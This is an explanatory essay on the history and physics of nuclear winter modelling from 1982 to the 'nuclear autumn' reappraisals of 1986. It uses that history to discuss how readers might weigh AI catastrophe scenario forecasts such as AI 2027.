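# Nuclear winter and AI scenario forecasts: the history of a modelled catastrophe and what it shows about warnings of superintelligence

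## What nuclear winter is and why AI forecasts are compared with it

Nuclear winter is a severe and lasting cooling of the Earth's surface that smoke from burning cities would cause after a nuclear war. Nobody has observed one, and the idea rests on calculation. Five American scientists, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, made the first numerical estimates of it in *Nuclear Winter*, a paper published in *Science* in December 1983 and known by their initials, TTAPS. Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* credited Turco with coining the phrase. Sagan, an astronomer whom millions of Americans knew from television, presented the idea to the public, and people have argued about the physics and the politics ever since.

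*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) reported that in September 2026 AI researchers, some of them at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade above zero. Some such warnings are detailed, dated stories about the next few years, backed by models. As with the 1983 paper, the catastrophe they describe has no precedent, and readers have to decide how much to believe before events can settle the matter.

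### From explosion to famine

A nuclear explosion over a city gives off a flash of heat that can set fire to buildings, vehicles and fuel kilometres away. The blast wave that follows puts out some of these fires and starts others. If enough material burns at once in light winds, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire whose central column of rising air draws in wind from every side. The dark part of the smoke is soot (black carbon). Rain washes some of it out early. The fire's heat lifts the rest, which keeps rising because soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. If it reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, no rain removes it, and it can stay there for years while winds spread it around the globe. Soot absorbs incoming sunlight but lets most of the Earth's heat escape to space, which *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review by Levi and Rothman, described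 as a greenhouse effect in reverse. The ground cools, rainfall drops and harvests fail, including in countries that took no part in the war.

Each link depends on the one before it. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, divides the chain into the war scenario, the fires and their fuel, the smoke, its rise, and its spread around the globe. Researchers can check some of these links against forest fires or volcanic eruptions, but not the whole chain. The latest official review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), warns that the overall uncertainty grows with each step.

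The quantity of smoke is the clearest example of how much difference this makes. Levi and Rothman multiplied together the plausible ranges for the area burned, the fuel on it, the share of fuel that turns to smoke and the share of smoke that survives the first rain, and got between 4 and 318 teragrams (Tg, or million tonnes). According to *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*, a mid-1980s article from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, less than about 50 Tg would cause mainly regional cooling, while more than about 300 Tg would bring darkness and cold to much of both hemispheres. So the uncertainty about smoke alone, before any climate modelling, covered outcomes from a regional disturbance to a global disaster.

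### Crutzen and Birks, 1982

Until 1982, scientists studying how a nuclear war would affect the atmosphere focused mostly on radioactive fallout, dust, and damage to the ozone layer, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light. That year the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences devoted an issue of its journal *Ambio* to the consequences of nuclear war. The chemists Paul Crutzen, of the Max Planck Institute in Mainz, and John Birks, of the University of Colorado, wrote the article on the atmosphere. Their paper drew new attention to smoke, although they had meant to deal with ozone and regional air quality, according to SCOPE's *Ecological and Agricultural Effects*, a later international assessment.

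To estimate the smoke, they assumed that a war of about 5,750 megatons (a megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT) would burn a million square kilometres of forest, roughly the combined area of Denmark, Norway and Sweden. A typical wildfire burns about a quarter of the plant matter in a forest, and each tonne that burns gives off some 75 kilograms of particles. Other measurements gave about half as much, so they put the total at 200 to 400 Tg (million tonnes) of smoke. They then assumed that the fires would last two months, that each particle would stay in the air for five to ten days, and that the smoke would spread over half of the Northern Hemisphere. This left between 0.1 and 0.5 grams of smoke above each square metre of ground, enough to cut summer noon sunlight by a factor of between 2 and 150.

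The second range is far wider than the first because each extra layer of smoke removes a fraction of the light that the layers above have let through. A modest uncertainty about the amount of smoke therefore becomes a very large uncertainty about the amount of light. Crutzen and Birks also left burning cities out of their figures because they lacked the data, though they thought these fires might matter enormously.

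They did predict famine, caused by darkness. If the war came in the growing season, they argued, the lack of light would nearly end farming in the Northern Hemisphere, and few who survived the explosions would escape hunger and disease in the following year. They did not calculate how cold the ground would get, and left that question to people with climate models. They expected land temperatures and winds to change, but wrote that little could be said with confidence about the climate. Some of the gases from the fires might even warm the surface. The Krakatoa eruption of 1883, they noted, had put a comparable mass of particles into the air and had affected global temperatures for only a few years, though they cautioned that volcanic particles and smoke differ.

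The TTAPS group was well placed to take it up because its members had studied volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and dust storms on Mars, in all of which particles high in an atmosphere alter the temperature below. They added smoke from burning cities to the smoke from burning forests, calculated the effect on temperature, and found that in their central example the interiors of continents would freeze for months.

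### The dispute in outline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 1982 | Crutzen and Birks publish their estimate of how far smoke would darken the sky |
| 30 October 1983 | Sagan describes nuclear winter in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement |
| 31 October and 1 November 1983 | Scientists present the findings at a conference in Washington |
| 20 November 1983 | American television broadcasts *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States |
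| 23 December 1983 | *Science* prints the TTAPS paper |
| 1986 | Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argue in *Foreign Affairs* for a milder and shorter cooling, the "nuclear autumn" |
| 1994 | Publication of significant new studies all but stops |
| 2007 | Research revives, with models of a war between India and Pakistan |
| 25 June 2025 | The National Academies release their report |

The order of publication in late 1983 mattered a good deal to the quarrel that followed. *Parade*, which went to more than 10 million American homes according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, came out almost eight weeks before the scientific paper. However, drafts of the paper had been circulating among atmospheric scientists since the spring.

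There is also a striking gap in the research. Scouras and colleagues reviewed the studies that model a whole war, from smoke to climate, along with selected policy papers. The number of publications peaked soon after TTAPS and fell to one or two a year by 1987, and almost none appeared from 1994 until 2007. The work since then has not produced agreement either. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025), an article about the National Academies report, includes the words "Scientists Are Divided" in its headline.

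### Models, scenarios, forecasts and worst cases

Much of the dispute over nuclear winter, and a fair amount of the current one over AI, comes from treating four different things as one. For example, an engineer in a river town might write a model, which is a set of equations that calculate the height of the water at the town bridge from rainfall in the hills. She then supposes that 80 millimetres of rain falls on Saturday, on ground that is already wet. Those supposed conditions are a scenario. The equations give a height of three metres for that scenario, whether it is likely or very unlikely.

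A forecast is a statement of what to expect. For example, a river will probably peak at a metre and a half this weekend, with one chance in twenty that it passes three. To work out a worst case, an engineer assumes the heaviest rain the hills could plausibly get and a jammed floodgate, and calculates a peak of six metres.

A dry Saturday would count somewhat against a forecast that had given heavy rain high odds. It would not be evidence for or against the equations, and it would not change the worst case, which only marked an outer limit.

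The TTAPS group ran its model on several dozen scenarios, according to Sagan (1983) in the *Parade* article *Nuclear Winter*. The baseline case, the study's central set of assumptions, was a war of 5,000 megatons with a fifth of the explosive power used on cities and industry. Sagan wrote that nobody knew how many megatons a real war would use, and the group did not try to forecast a war. It forecast that if such a war happened, the most probable effects on the climate would be serious, although Turco and colleagues called their results "necessarily imprecise".

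Readers could easily lose track of that "if", and of which case they were reading about. Sagan also told them that only 100 megatons, all exploded over cities, would bring cold and dark almost as severe as in the baseline war. Levi and Rothman objected that this was a special case, because it required every bomb to fall on a built-up city centre and each fire to produce more smoke than the baseline assumed. Scouras and colleagues recount that other critics at the time dismissed the wars in these studies as unrealistic and generally worst cases.

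Speakers were still making the same complaint in 2025, at the launch of the National Academies report. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, they asked for less attention to extreme cases and more to the "realm of possible outcomes". The report sets out four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 nuclear detonations. It contains no modelling of its own and, unlike the 1983 paper, attaches no temperatures or other climate outcomes to its scenarios.

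### AI scenario forecasts and the two lessons

An AI scenario forecast combines two of the four. It describes one specific course of events in detail, usually up to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task), and presents that course as a guide to what is likely. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quotes the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying in an interview that AI would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so".

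A scenario has to pick one date, which readers can mistake for the forecasters' median estimate. In November 2025 the group added a note to its website explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year at the time of publication, while its median dates, the ones with even odds of coming earlier or later, were somewhat further off. Other groups avoid this confusion by writing several scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes one in which progress hits technical limits and levels off, so readers are unlikely to take the whole set for a prediction. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* said it could be read as either a scenario forecast or speculative fiction, and recommended both readings.

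People have compared AI with nuclear winter for more than one reason. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), compares the dangers themselves, and describes AI's as more like nuclear winter than like the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. The forecasts are compared because of the kind of evidence available for them. Sagan conceded that nuclear war could be studied only through theory, and later added that nobody could run the experiment more than once. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with an unknown number of cartridges in the revolver, where doubt about the number is a poor reason to pull the trigger. People who warn of superintelligence can use the same argument, though sceptics can reply that it would excuse almost any model, however bad.

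People draw two opposite lessons from how the nuclear winter forecasts turned out. One is that a dramatic model misled the public. *Nuclear Winter Hysterics*, a letter published in the science newspaper The Scientist at the end of the 1980s, bluntly claims that Crutzen and Birks wrote a popularised study to support the movement against nuclear weapons, and that TTAPS reworked the idea with a new computer model. On this view, better models produced smaller numbers only after the frightening early ones had made headlines and swayed the public. Readers who accept this view will expect AI forecasts to become less severe in the same way.

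The other lesson is that people dropped a serious warning too early. Scouras and colleagues point out that when the studies stopped in 1994, the American and Russian arsenals were still large and nobody had disproved the central conclusion that a nuclear war could fundamentally alter the Earth's climate. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon, whose father was a close friend of Sagan's, told Smithsonian magazine that the best word for the reaction was "denial". A reader who accepts this version will see the mockery of AI scenarios as a repeat of that reaction.

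Both versions use the same dates. They differ on whether the milder results of 1986 or the models since 2007 are more accurate, and on whether the research stopped because the evidence had weakened or because the Cold War had ended and the subject no longer seemed urgent.

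## How the 1983 model got from warheads to freezing

Whether the 1983 result was an exaggeration depends on what went into it. The TTAPS calculation started from a list of nuclear explosions and ended with a land surface temperature. The group had to put a number on every step in between, using measurements for some and educated guesses for others.

The climate part of the model came out of the group's earlier work on volcanoes. Sagan reported in *Parade* that its estimates of how much large eruptions should cool the Earth, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with actual measurements. This was a real test, but on an easier problem than nuclear winter, where the predicted cooling was dozens of times larger and came from black smoke rather than pale volcanic haze.

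### The wars

Sagan, in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article for the journal *Foreign Affairs*, described five of the group's wars in detail.

| War | Megatons | Explosions | Share on cities and industry | Share exploded at ground level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% | 57% |
| Military targets only | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% | 50% |
| Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | 0% |
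| Military targets only, "severe" | 5,000 | 700 | 0% | 100% |
| All targets, "severe" | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% | 63% |

For wars not labelled "severe", including the baseline, the group used what it considered the most probable value of each uncertain quantity, such as the size of dust particles or the frequency of firestorms. For the severe wars it chose less favourable values that it still considered plausible, which made the 10,000-megaton case much closer to a worst case than the baseline was.

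Sagan put the American and Soviet arsenals at about 13,000 megatons, and argued that even most military planners doubted a small nuclear war could stay small. Officials often said they did not target cities as such. He replied that airfields, command centres, refineries and arms factories lie in or beside cities, especially in Europe, so an attack on them would burn the cities anyway.

### Fires and smoke

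Before 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union exploded hundreds of megatons in the open air, and nobody detected any effect on the climate. Sagan attributed this to the tests being spread over many years, above desert scrub, coral atolls and tundra, and setting no fires. A war would set thousands of fires at once, so the modellers first had to estimate the area that would burn.

Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues (1983), at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory in California, examined the assumptions in a draft of the TTAPS paper. Their report, *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange*, describes how the TTAPS group estimated the smoke from burning cities. The group calculated the area around each explosion where the flash would deliver at least 10 calories of heat per square centimetre, then doubled it because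 fires spread. It assumed that fires would take hold in half of the urban areas bombed and consume half of the burnable material there. Of the mass that burned, 5% would become smoke, and rain would remove a quarter of that smoke close to the fire. For a war of 10,000 megatons, this gave about 350 Tg of smoke.

For the published baseline the group halved the size of the war and lowered the share of burned material that turns into smoke. Sagan's notes give enough detail to redo the sum for cities. In the inner cities, 12,000 square kilometres burned, each square metre lost 100 kilograms of material, and 1.1% of this rose as smoke. The suburbs had less to burn per square metre but covered far more ground, 230,000 square kilometres, which is a little less than the area of the United Kingdom:

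Inner cities: 1.2 × 10¹⁰ m² × 100 kg/m² × 0.011 ≈ 13 Tg

Suburbs: 2.3 × 10¹¹ m² × 15 kg/m² × 0.036 ≈ 124 Tg

Suburbs produced about nine-tenths of the city smoke. Burning countryside brought the total to more than 200 Tg, according to *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*, the later Livermore article. The article also identified a weakness in TTAPS, which had assumed the continent's average forest cover around every military target. Most American missile fields lie among farmland or prairie, which would give off much less smoke.

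The city figures were no more certain. Tarter and colleagues thought that it might take 15 calories per square centimetre to start fires, that cities might hold half as much fuel as the draft assumed, and that the share turning into smoke could be ten times lower. They also noted that more of the fuel might burn and less rain might fall, which would make matters worse. They settled on 150 Tg of smoke from cities, uncertain by a factor of at least five, and warned that the total could be off by more than a factor of ten. Fires in a bombed city are also hard to predict in principle because, as Scouras and colleagues point out, ruptured gas lines would feed them and rubble from collapsed buildings could snuff them out.

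The height of the smoke matters nearly as much as the amount. Smoke near the ground warms the surrounding air, which keeps the surface warm, while smoke several kilometres up gives off its heat to space and the ground below cools. The TTAPS draft put most city smoke between one and eight kilometres up, within the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. It also assumed that firestorms would carry 40 Tg higher, to the upper troposphere and lower stratosphere, which the Livermore scientists considered unlikely.

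The group then assumed that rain would wash particles out of the whole troposphere at the rates of the ordinary atmosphere, in which a particle lasts between 10 and 20 days. This probably removed the smoke too fast. Smoke warms the upper air while the ground cools, which stops air from rising, and there is little rain without rising air.

Smoke particles also collide and stick together. As the clumps grow, they block less sunlight than the same mass of fine particles and begin to trap heat rising from the ground. MacCracken (1983) wrote in the conference paper *Nuclear War Preliminary Estimates of the Climatic Effects of a Nuclear Exchange* that the early radiation calculations assumed no such growth, and that the sharp cooling depended on this assumption.

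### How smoke dims the sun

The light that gets through depends on the optical depth of the smoke, usually written τ:

τ = kM / A

M is the mass of smoke in grams and A is the area that it covers in square metres. The remaining quantity, k, is the area of sunlight that one gram of smoke blocks. With the sun overhead, the share of direct sunlight that reaches the ground is

T = e^(−τ)

where e is about 2.718. This is the same layer-by-layer dimming that made Crutzen and Birks's range for sunlight so wide: if one layer lets half the light through, two let through a quarter and three an eighth.

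MacCracken, who took most of the smoke's optical properties from TTAPS, calculated that 207 Tg of smoke spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere would have an optical depth of slightly more than four. The hemisphere covers 2.55 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so there would be about 0.8 grams of smoke above each square metre. Dividing the optical depth by this figure gives a k of about 5 square metres per gram. The same k gives the following results for other amounts of smoke.

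| Smoke (Tg) | Optical depth | Direct sunlight that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 38% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 14% |
| 150 | 2.9 | 5% |
| 200 | 3.9 | 2% |
| 300 | 5.9 | 0.3% |

Cutting the smoke from 200 to 100 Tg lets in seven times as much direct sunlight, and cutting it from 300 to 150 Tg lets in nineteen times as much. Halving the smoke changes the share of light that gets through to its square root, so the same correction makes a larger proportional difference in darker cases. Halving k has the same effect. So does halving the burned area, the fuel or the share of fuel that becomes smoke, because M is proportional to each. Livermore's tenfold uncertainty makes a very large difference. With 20 Tg instead of 200, about two-thirds of direct sunlight reaches the ground.

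The formula overstates the dimming by treating scattered light as lost, although much of it still reaches the ground as a diffuse glow. About half of the optical depth in MacCracken's calculation came from scattering. The formula also assumes that the sun is overhead, which makes the dimming look too small, because light from a sun 30 degrees above the horizon crosses twice as much smoke. For smoke, the two errors seem to cancel fairly well. Tarter and colleagues used a fuller calculation and found that half a gram of smoke per square metre could cut visible light by more than 90%, and the formula gives 92%.

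### From darkness to cold

TTAPS calculated temperature from the loss of light with a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air divided into layers. The model adds up the sunlight and heat radiation entering and leaving each layer and adjusts the layer's temperature. Where the air below becomes too warm compared with the air above, the model moves heat upwards, as rising air would. The group adapted a column model that Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald had published in 1967 for studying the ordinary climate.

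Land stores very little heat, and in the TTAPS model it stored none, so the temperature fell within days once smoke cut off the sunlight. In the baseline case, it dropped by about 35 °C and stayed below freezing for more than a month. A drop of that size from the Northern Hemisphere's annual average surface temperature of about 15 °C gives roughly −20 °C.

In MacCracken's very similar column model, land temperatures fell by more than 30 °C within two weeks. They partly recovered between the second and sixth weeks as rain removed the smoke, then rose slowly because dust and gases in the stratosphere took much longer to clear.

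According to Sagan, average daylight across the hemisphere fell to a few percent of normal in the baseline war and took a year or more to recover fully. Where most of the bombs fell, it might be too dark to see at midday for over a week. In the severe 10,000-megaton war, average daylight fell to about 0.1% of normal. Even the mildest of the five wars produced a temporary cooling of around 10 °C, comparable to the long-term drop in an ice age.

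### Why a small war on cities could rival a large one on silos

Sagan thought the most unexpected result came from the war of only 100 megatons. In this scenario, 1,000 bombs, each about eight times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, exploded over the centres of 100 cities in NATO and Warsaw Pact countries. Daylight fell to a few percent of normal, as it did in the baseline war, which had fifty times the explosive power. But temperatures recovered sooner and returned to within a degree of normal.

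The difference comes from what each kind of attack puts into the air. Missile silos are underground and hardened, so an attacker uses powerful bombs exploded at or near ground level, which throw up soil. Smaller bombs exploded in the air are enough for cities, which are full of material that burns and produces soot. For the 3,000-megaton attack on military targets, the group assumed that nothing caught fire and that each megaton lifted 25,000 tonnes of fine dust into the upper atmosphere. That makes at most 75 Tg of dust, which blocks much less sunlight than the same amount of soot would because dust mainly scatters light. Tarter and colleagues calculated that the dust from the larger war they modelled would cut direct sunlight by about 60% after a few weeks, but total sunlight by only about 15%.

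Levi and Rothman called the 100-megaton war a special case, and the arithmetic supports this. The war would have to produce about 150 Tg of smoke to reduce daylight to a few percent. The group assumed that 3.3% of the material burned in this war became smoke. At 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the bombs would then have to burn about 45,000 square kilometres of inner city, or 45 for each bomb. The baseline war burned only 12,000. For that war, the group also assumed that just 1.1% of inner-city fuel became smoke. At that rate, the 100-megaton war would produce 50 Tg, and 38% of direct sunlight would get through instead of 5%.

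The 100-megaton figure was therefore much less secure than the general point that a war's explosive power is a poor guide to its effect on the climate, which none of this refutes. Sagan put the threshold for severe effects very roughly at 100 Tg of smoke, then used that threshold to argue for far smaller arsenals.

### What a single column leaves out

The TTAPS model represented the atmosphere as a column of air, with no oceans beside the land, no winds to carry heat or smoke sideways, no day and night, and no seasons. MacCracken tested several simplifications by changing one or two at a time in his own column model. Each of his cases with smoke also included dust and changes in stratospheric gases.

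| Conditions | Largest cooling | When it came |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke over land, normal rain | 30 °C | Days 10 to 20 |
| Smoke over land, less rain | 60 °C | Days 30 to 60 |
| Smoke over land, much less rain | 70 °C | Day 50 |
| Smoke over land, less rain, no clouds | 80 °C | Days 30 to 70 |
| Smoke over ocean, less rain | 3 °C | Day 50 |
| Dust and gases without smoke, over land, less rain | 7 °C | Day 60 |

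The ocean makes the biggest difference. Under the same smoke, the model's land cooled by 60 °C and its water by 3 °C, because the sea stores so much heat. On the real Earth, winds would carry some of that heat ashore, and the large temperature difference between sea and land would strengthen those winds. Sagan acknowledged that coasts would suffer less than continental interiors.

Another simplification was to spread the smoke evenly over the whole hemisphere from the first day. MacCracken fed 207 Tg of smoke into a model of the winds, with fires in the Ohio River basin, the southwestern United States, the Rhine Valley and around Moscow. After three days the average optical depth over the hemisphere was 3.8, but most of the hemisphere had no smoke above it, while some large regions had an optical depth above 20. This patchiness matters because direct sunlight falls exponentially with optical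 depth. Smoke with an optical depth of 3.8 everywhere lets through about 2% of direct sunlight. If the same smoke covers only half the hemisphere, that half is almost black, but the other half gets full sun and the average is 50%. By thirty days, with normal rain, the average optical depth had fallen to about 1, and the smoke was still patchy.

Leaving out the seasons affected the final temperature more than it affected the size of the drop. The group started from an annual average, which is much colder than the middle of a continent in July. Physics Today reported that temperatures would go below freezing "even in summer". A drop of 35 °C from a summer day of 25 °C would still end below freezing, at minus 10 °C, but this is milder than the baseline's minus 20 °C.

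Sagan acknowledged some of these problems. He wrote that winds might reduce the cooling by some 30%, for example from 40 °C to 30 °C, and that he ignored this correction "to provide a small margin of safety". He also ignored the likelihood that smoke would stay up longer than the model allowed. MacCracken's first runs used a two-dimensional model, which had latitude as well as height and a rough division into land and sea. The greatest cooling over land, averaged over the hemisphere, was much smaller than in the column. Reducing the rain made this cooling only slightly larger but much longer, so that after three months the land was still almost as cold as it had been after ten days with normal rain. The TTAPS column therefore probably made the cold too deep and too short. Three-dimensional models soon afterwards also found less average cooling over land than the column had, but similar changes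 in the middle of continents.

### The Livermore study of August 1983

The report by Tarter and colleagues is dated 15 August 1983, four months before *Science* printed the TTAPS paper. It was an internal document barred from outside distribution, and the National Security Archive's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) made it widely available. Tarter and colleagues worked for a laboratory that designed nuclear weapons, so they had no obvious motive to help the disarmament movement.

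They modelled a war close to the TTAPS baseline, with about 5,300 megatons and 6,300 warheads. It burned 13,000 Tg of fuel in cities and forests and produced 208 Tg of smoke. They concluded that visible light at the surface could fall by 90% or more and that continental land could cool by up to 30 °C. The 30 °C figure appeared near the top of the overview. The climate chapter gave a smaller average cooling of 5 to 10 °C over Northern Hemisphere land, and perhaps several times that in the middle of continents. This average came from the laboratory's two-dimensional model, whereas the column model in the TTAPS draft had produced an average of 30 °C for land. The National Security Archive noted that the Livermore authors wrote of cooling, not freezing.

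Rainfall also dropped, by 20 to 30% over the cooled land. The paper admitted that its models moved and removed smoke as if the atmosphere were in its normal state. It called this assumption "clearly not valid" but said that nobody had the tools to do better.

The agreement with TTAPS is good evidence that the step from smoke to cold was broadly sound, but much weaker evidence of how much smoke there would be. Livermore had started from the TTAPS draft and adjusted its figures, and the groups working on the problem that summer all assumed roughly the same war. Sagan told his readers that half a dozen calculations had confirmed the result. *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War* called the agreement among the later models "somewhat deceptive", partly because they began with the same assumptions about smoke.

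### From cold to biological collapse

In the same issue of *Science*, Paul Ehrlich and nineteen colleagues, most of them biologists and ecologists, published a companion paper on how the cold and dark would affect living things. Sagan co-wrote both papers and explained the argument in an article in *Foreign Affairs*.

A cooling of 12 to 15 °C alone would wipe out wheat and corn production in the United States, even with farms and machinery intact, and a cooling of one degree would nearly end wheat growing in Canada. At a few percent of normal daylight, many plants make barely enough sugar to stay alive, and at 0.1% they make none. The ground would freeze to a depth of about a metre, and in many cases fresh water would freeze too. Stored grain might feed the survivors for more than a year, but cities hold only about a week's food, and without transport most people could not reach the rest.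 Countries far from the war would also starve if they depended on imported food, as Japan did for 75% of its supply.

Survivors could not rely much on wild plants and animals. Two-thirds of all species live within 25 degrees of the equator, where temperatures hardly change during the year, so even a moderate cold spell could kill them. Darkness would stop the growth of phytoplankton, the microscopic plants on which fish ultimately depend. As the smoke cleared, sunlight would return with two to four times the usual ultraviolet radiation, because the explosions would have damaged the ozone layer. By then, radioactive fallout would have weakened the immune systems of people and animals.

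The biologists' most quoted conclusion, drawn from this combination, was that the "extinction of the human species itself cannot be excluded". This is a much weaker claim than a prediction of extinction, because it means only that nobody could show that some people would survive.

The evidence for famine was considerably better than the evidence for extinction. MacCracken estimated that land in the middle latitudes would cool by 10 to 15 °C, less than half the TTAPS figure but still around the level at which American wheat and corn would fail. If the smoke estimate was roughly right, the harvest would fail in either model. Extinction required cold, darkness, radiation and poisonous smoke to do more damage together than they would separately, almost everywhere. Sagan conceded that nobody had tested that combination, even in an aquarium.

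## The three-dimensional models that produced "nuclear autumn"

The TTAPS model simulated a column of air with no wind and no sea beside it. Between 1983 and 1986 several groups repeated the calculation with general circulation models, which researchers normally use to simulate the climate. Such a model divides the atmosphere into boxes, calculates the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each, works out how neighbouring boxes affect one another, and then repeats the process for the next moment. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado had a model that included continents, oceans and seasons, though its boxes were about 500 kilometres across, too large to represent individual cities or thunderstorms.

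### Oceans, winds and seasons

Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, ran the first of these models in 1983. Their computer was ten times faster than an IBM Personal Computer but had less memory, according to *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict*, a review for the US Air Force (Muench, Banta and colleagues, 1988). Like the TTAPS group, they started with annual average temperatures and smoke thick enough to block nearly all direct sunlight. In the model, continental interiors cooled by 20 to 40 °C within three weeks and took three to five months to recover halfway. The oceans made the cooling somewhat weaker than in the column models. The smoke also disrupted the winds that bring rain to the tropics. Turco thought the model's resolution and treatment of radiation were inadequate, but he praised the two men for doing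 it first.

In March 1984 an NCAR group published a more detailed calculation, *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (Covey, Schneider and Thompson, 1984). They simulated an even layer of smoke between 30 and 60 degrees north, from 1 to 11 kilometres up. Its optical depth was 3, so about 5% of direct sunlight from overhead would get through. They kept the sea at a constant temperature. Cess (1985), in *Illustrative Effects of Atmospheric Smoke and Dust upon Solar Radiation*, accepted this because the sea's temperature would hardly change in the 20 days simulated.

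They ran the model for three seasons. After 10 to 15 days, the land under the smoke was on average 25 °C colder than normal in July, 18 °C colder in April and only 4 °C colder in January, when there is little sunlight to lose. The July cooling is about 30% less than the 35 °C in the TTAPS baseline, the same reduction that Sagan had suggested for winds but left out. The match is partly luck, because TTAPS used the year's average sunlight rather than July's stronger sunlight.

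These averages hide large regional differences. Ten days into the July run, most of North America and Asia north of 30 degrees was below freezing, while western Europe and the western United States cooled far less. Sea air flowed far inland above the cold surface layer, and turbulence mixed some of its warmth downwards. How much warmth reached the ground depended on the model. In an Oregon State University model set up to copy the NCAR run, the land cooled by about 7 °C more. The researchers who ran it attributed most of the difference to stronger downward mixing in the NCAR model, which Covey's group also questioned. The oceans certainly reduced the cooling, but nobody knew exactly how much.

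### Why sun-heated smoke lasts longer

Covey and colleagues had fixed their smoke in place, although the winds in their model would have carried it upwards and into the Southern Hemisphere. In a study published in 1985, Thompson let the smoke move. He released 180 Tg over the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries in two days, at heights up to 7 kilometres. Within ten days of a July war, some smoke had reached nearly everywhere north of 10 degrees north. Some of it rose above 20 kilometres in the summer sun. When Thompson released it all below 2 kilometres, it took about five days to rise and then behaved in much the same way.

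Spreading thinned the smoke but barely reduced the cooling. In Thompson's model, mid-latitude land cooled by 23 °C with the baseline 180 Tg of smoke, by 14 °C with 60 Tg and by 26 °C with 540 Tg. Once smoke blocks most of the light, adding more has little effect on the temperature, so an error in the smoke estimate matters most at the lower end. However, the model did not simulate the removal of smoke, which made its results too cold.

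In a study published in 1986, Robert Malone and colleagues at the Los Alamos National Laboratory rewrote the NCAR model with 20 layers instead of 9 and added the removal of smoke by rain, which had been missing. Smoke was now washed out wherever the model produced rain. To test the model, they put in particles that did not absorb sunlight, and it removed them at about the rate other scientists had estimated from observations of ordinary pollutants. They then simulated the release of smoke over the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union for a week, and followed the smoke until day 40.

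| Smoke released | Season and height | Share left on day 40 | Lifetime at the day-40 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | July, 0–9 km | 7% | 17 days |
| 20 Tg | July, 0–9 km | 22% | 40 days |
| 60 Tg | July, 0–9 km | 35% | 105 days |
| 170 Tg | July, 0–9 km | 36% | 180 days |
| 500 Tg | July, 0–9 km | 28% | 217 days |
| 170 Tg | July, 2–5 km | 32% | 150 days |
| 170 Tg | January, 0–9 km | 14% | 45 days |
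| 170 Tg | January, 2–5 km | 4% | 14 days |

The lifetime is the time the smoke takes to fall to about 37% of its initial amount. TTAPS assumed a lifetime of 10 to 20 days in the lower atmosphere, which would leave between 2% and 14% of the smoke after 40 days. In the July run with 170 Tg, 36% remained, or about 61 Tg.

Rain removed about 40% of the smoke in the first six days. But the sun was heating the remaining smoke, and the air around it became up to 100 °C warmer than normal at a height of 15 kilometres over the Arctic. This warmth kept rain clouds from forming. The base of the stratosphere also dropped by 5 to 7 kilometres, which left most of the remaining smoke above it, out of reach of the rain. Malone's group ran the same case with particles that did not absorb sunlight. Nearly all of these washed out, and the few that were left stayed mostly below 5 kilometres. Since the runs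 differed only in this property of the particles, they are strong evidence that solar heating kept the smoke up, at least in the model.

This effect, which made nuclear winter last longer than TTAPS had estimated, needed strong sun and a lot of smoke. With 5 Tg of smoke in July, or with low smoke in January, the smoke's lifetime was close to normal.

Rain was the weakest part of these models. According to Muench and colleagues, their rainfall was typically wrong by 30 to 50% even for the normal atmosphere. The models also could not show what happened in the first few days, when the smoke would still be in separate plumes. Most assessments assumed that rain would remove a third to a half of the smoke near the fires. When Robert Banta, one of the Air Force reviewers, simulated the cloud above a burning city in detail, rain usually removed less than 5% of the smoke. In a British Meteorological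 Office model, by contrast, sunlight on a patch of smoke 150 kilometres wide produced new clouds with enough water for rain within twelve hours. But that rain would have evaporated in the dry air below, and the model did not calculate whether the water would pick up any smoke.

### *Nuclear Winter Reappraised*

In 1986 the NCAR group added rain and several other previously omitted effects to its model. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) presented the results in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had made the original case. For any given amount of smoke, there was much less cooling than in earlier studies.

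The largest correction that Muench and colleagues quantify came from including the infrared radiation that smoke gives off, some of which warms the ground. This made the surface about 6 °C warmer. A separate column model by Ramaswamy and Kiehl gave 7 °C. The clumping of smoke particles, which the early calculations had left out, also reduced the cooling. Dust from ground-level explosions increased it. Ramaswamy and Kiehl found that dust deepened the cooling from 32 to 40 °C, but they had assumed three times as much dust as a later official estimate, and dust mattered much less in the NCAR model.

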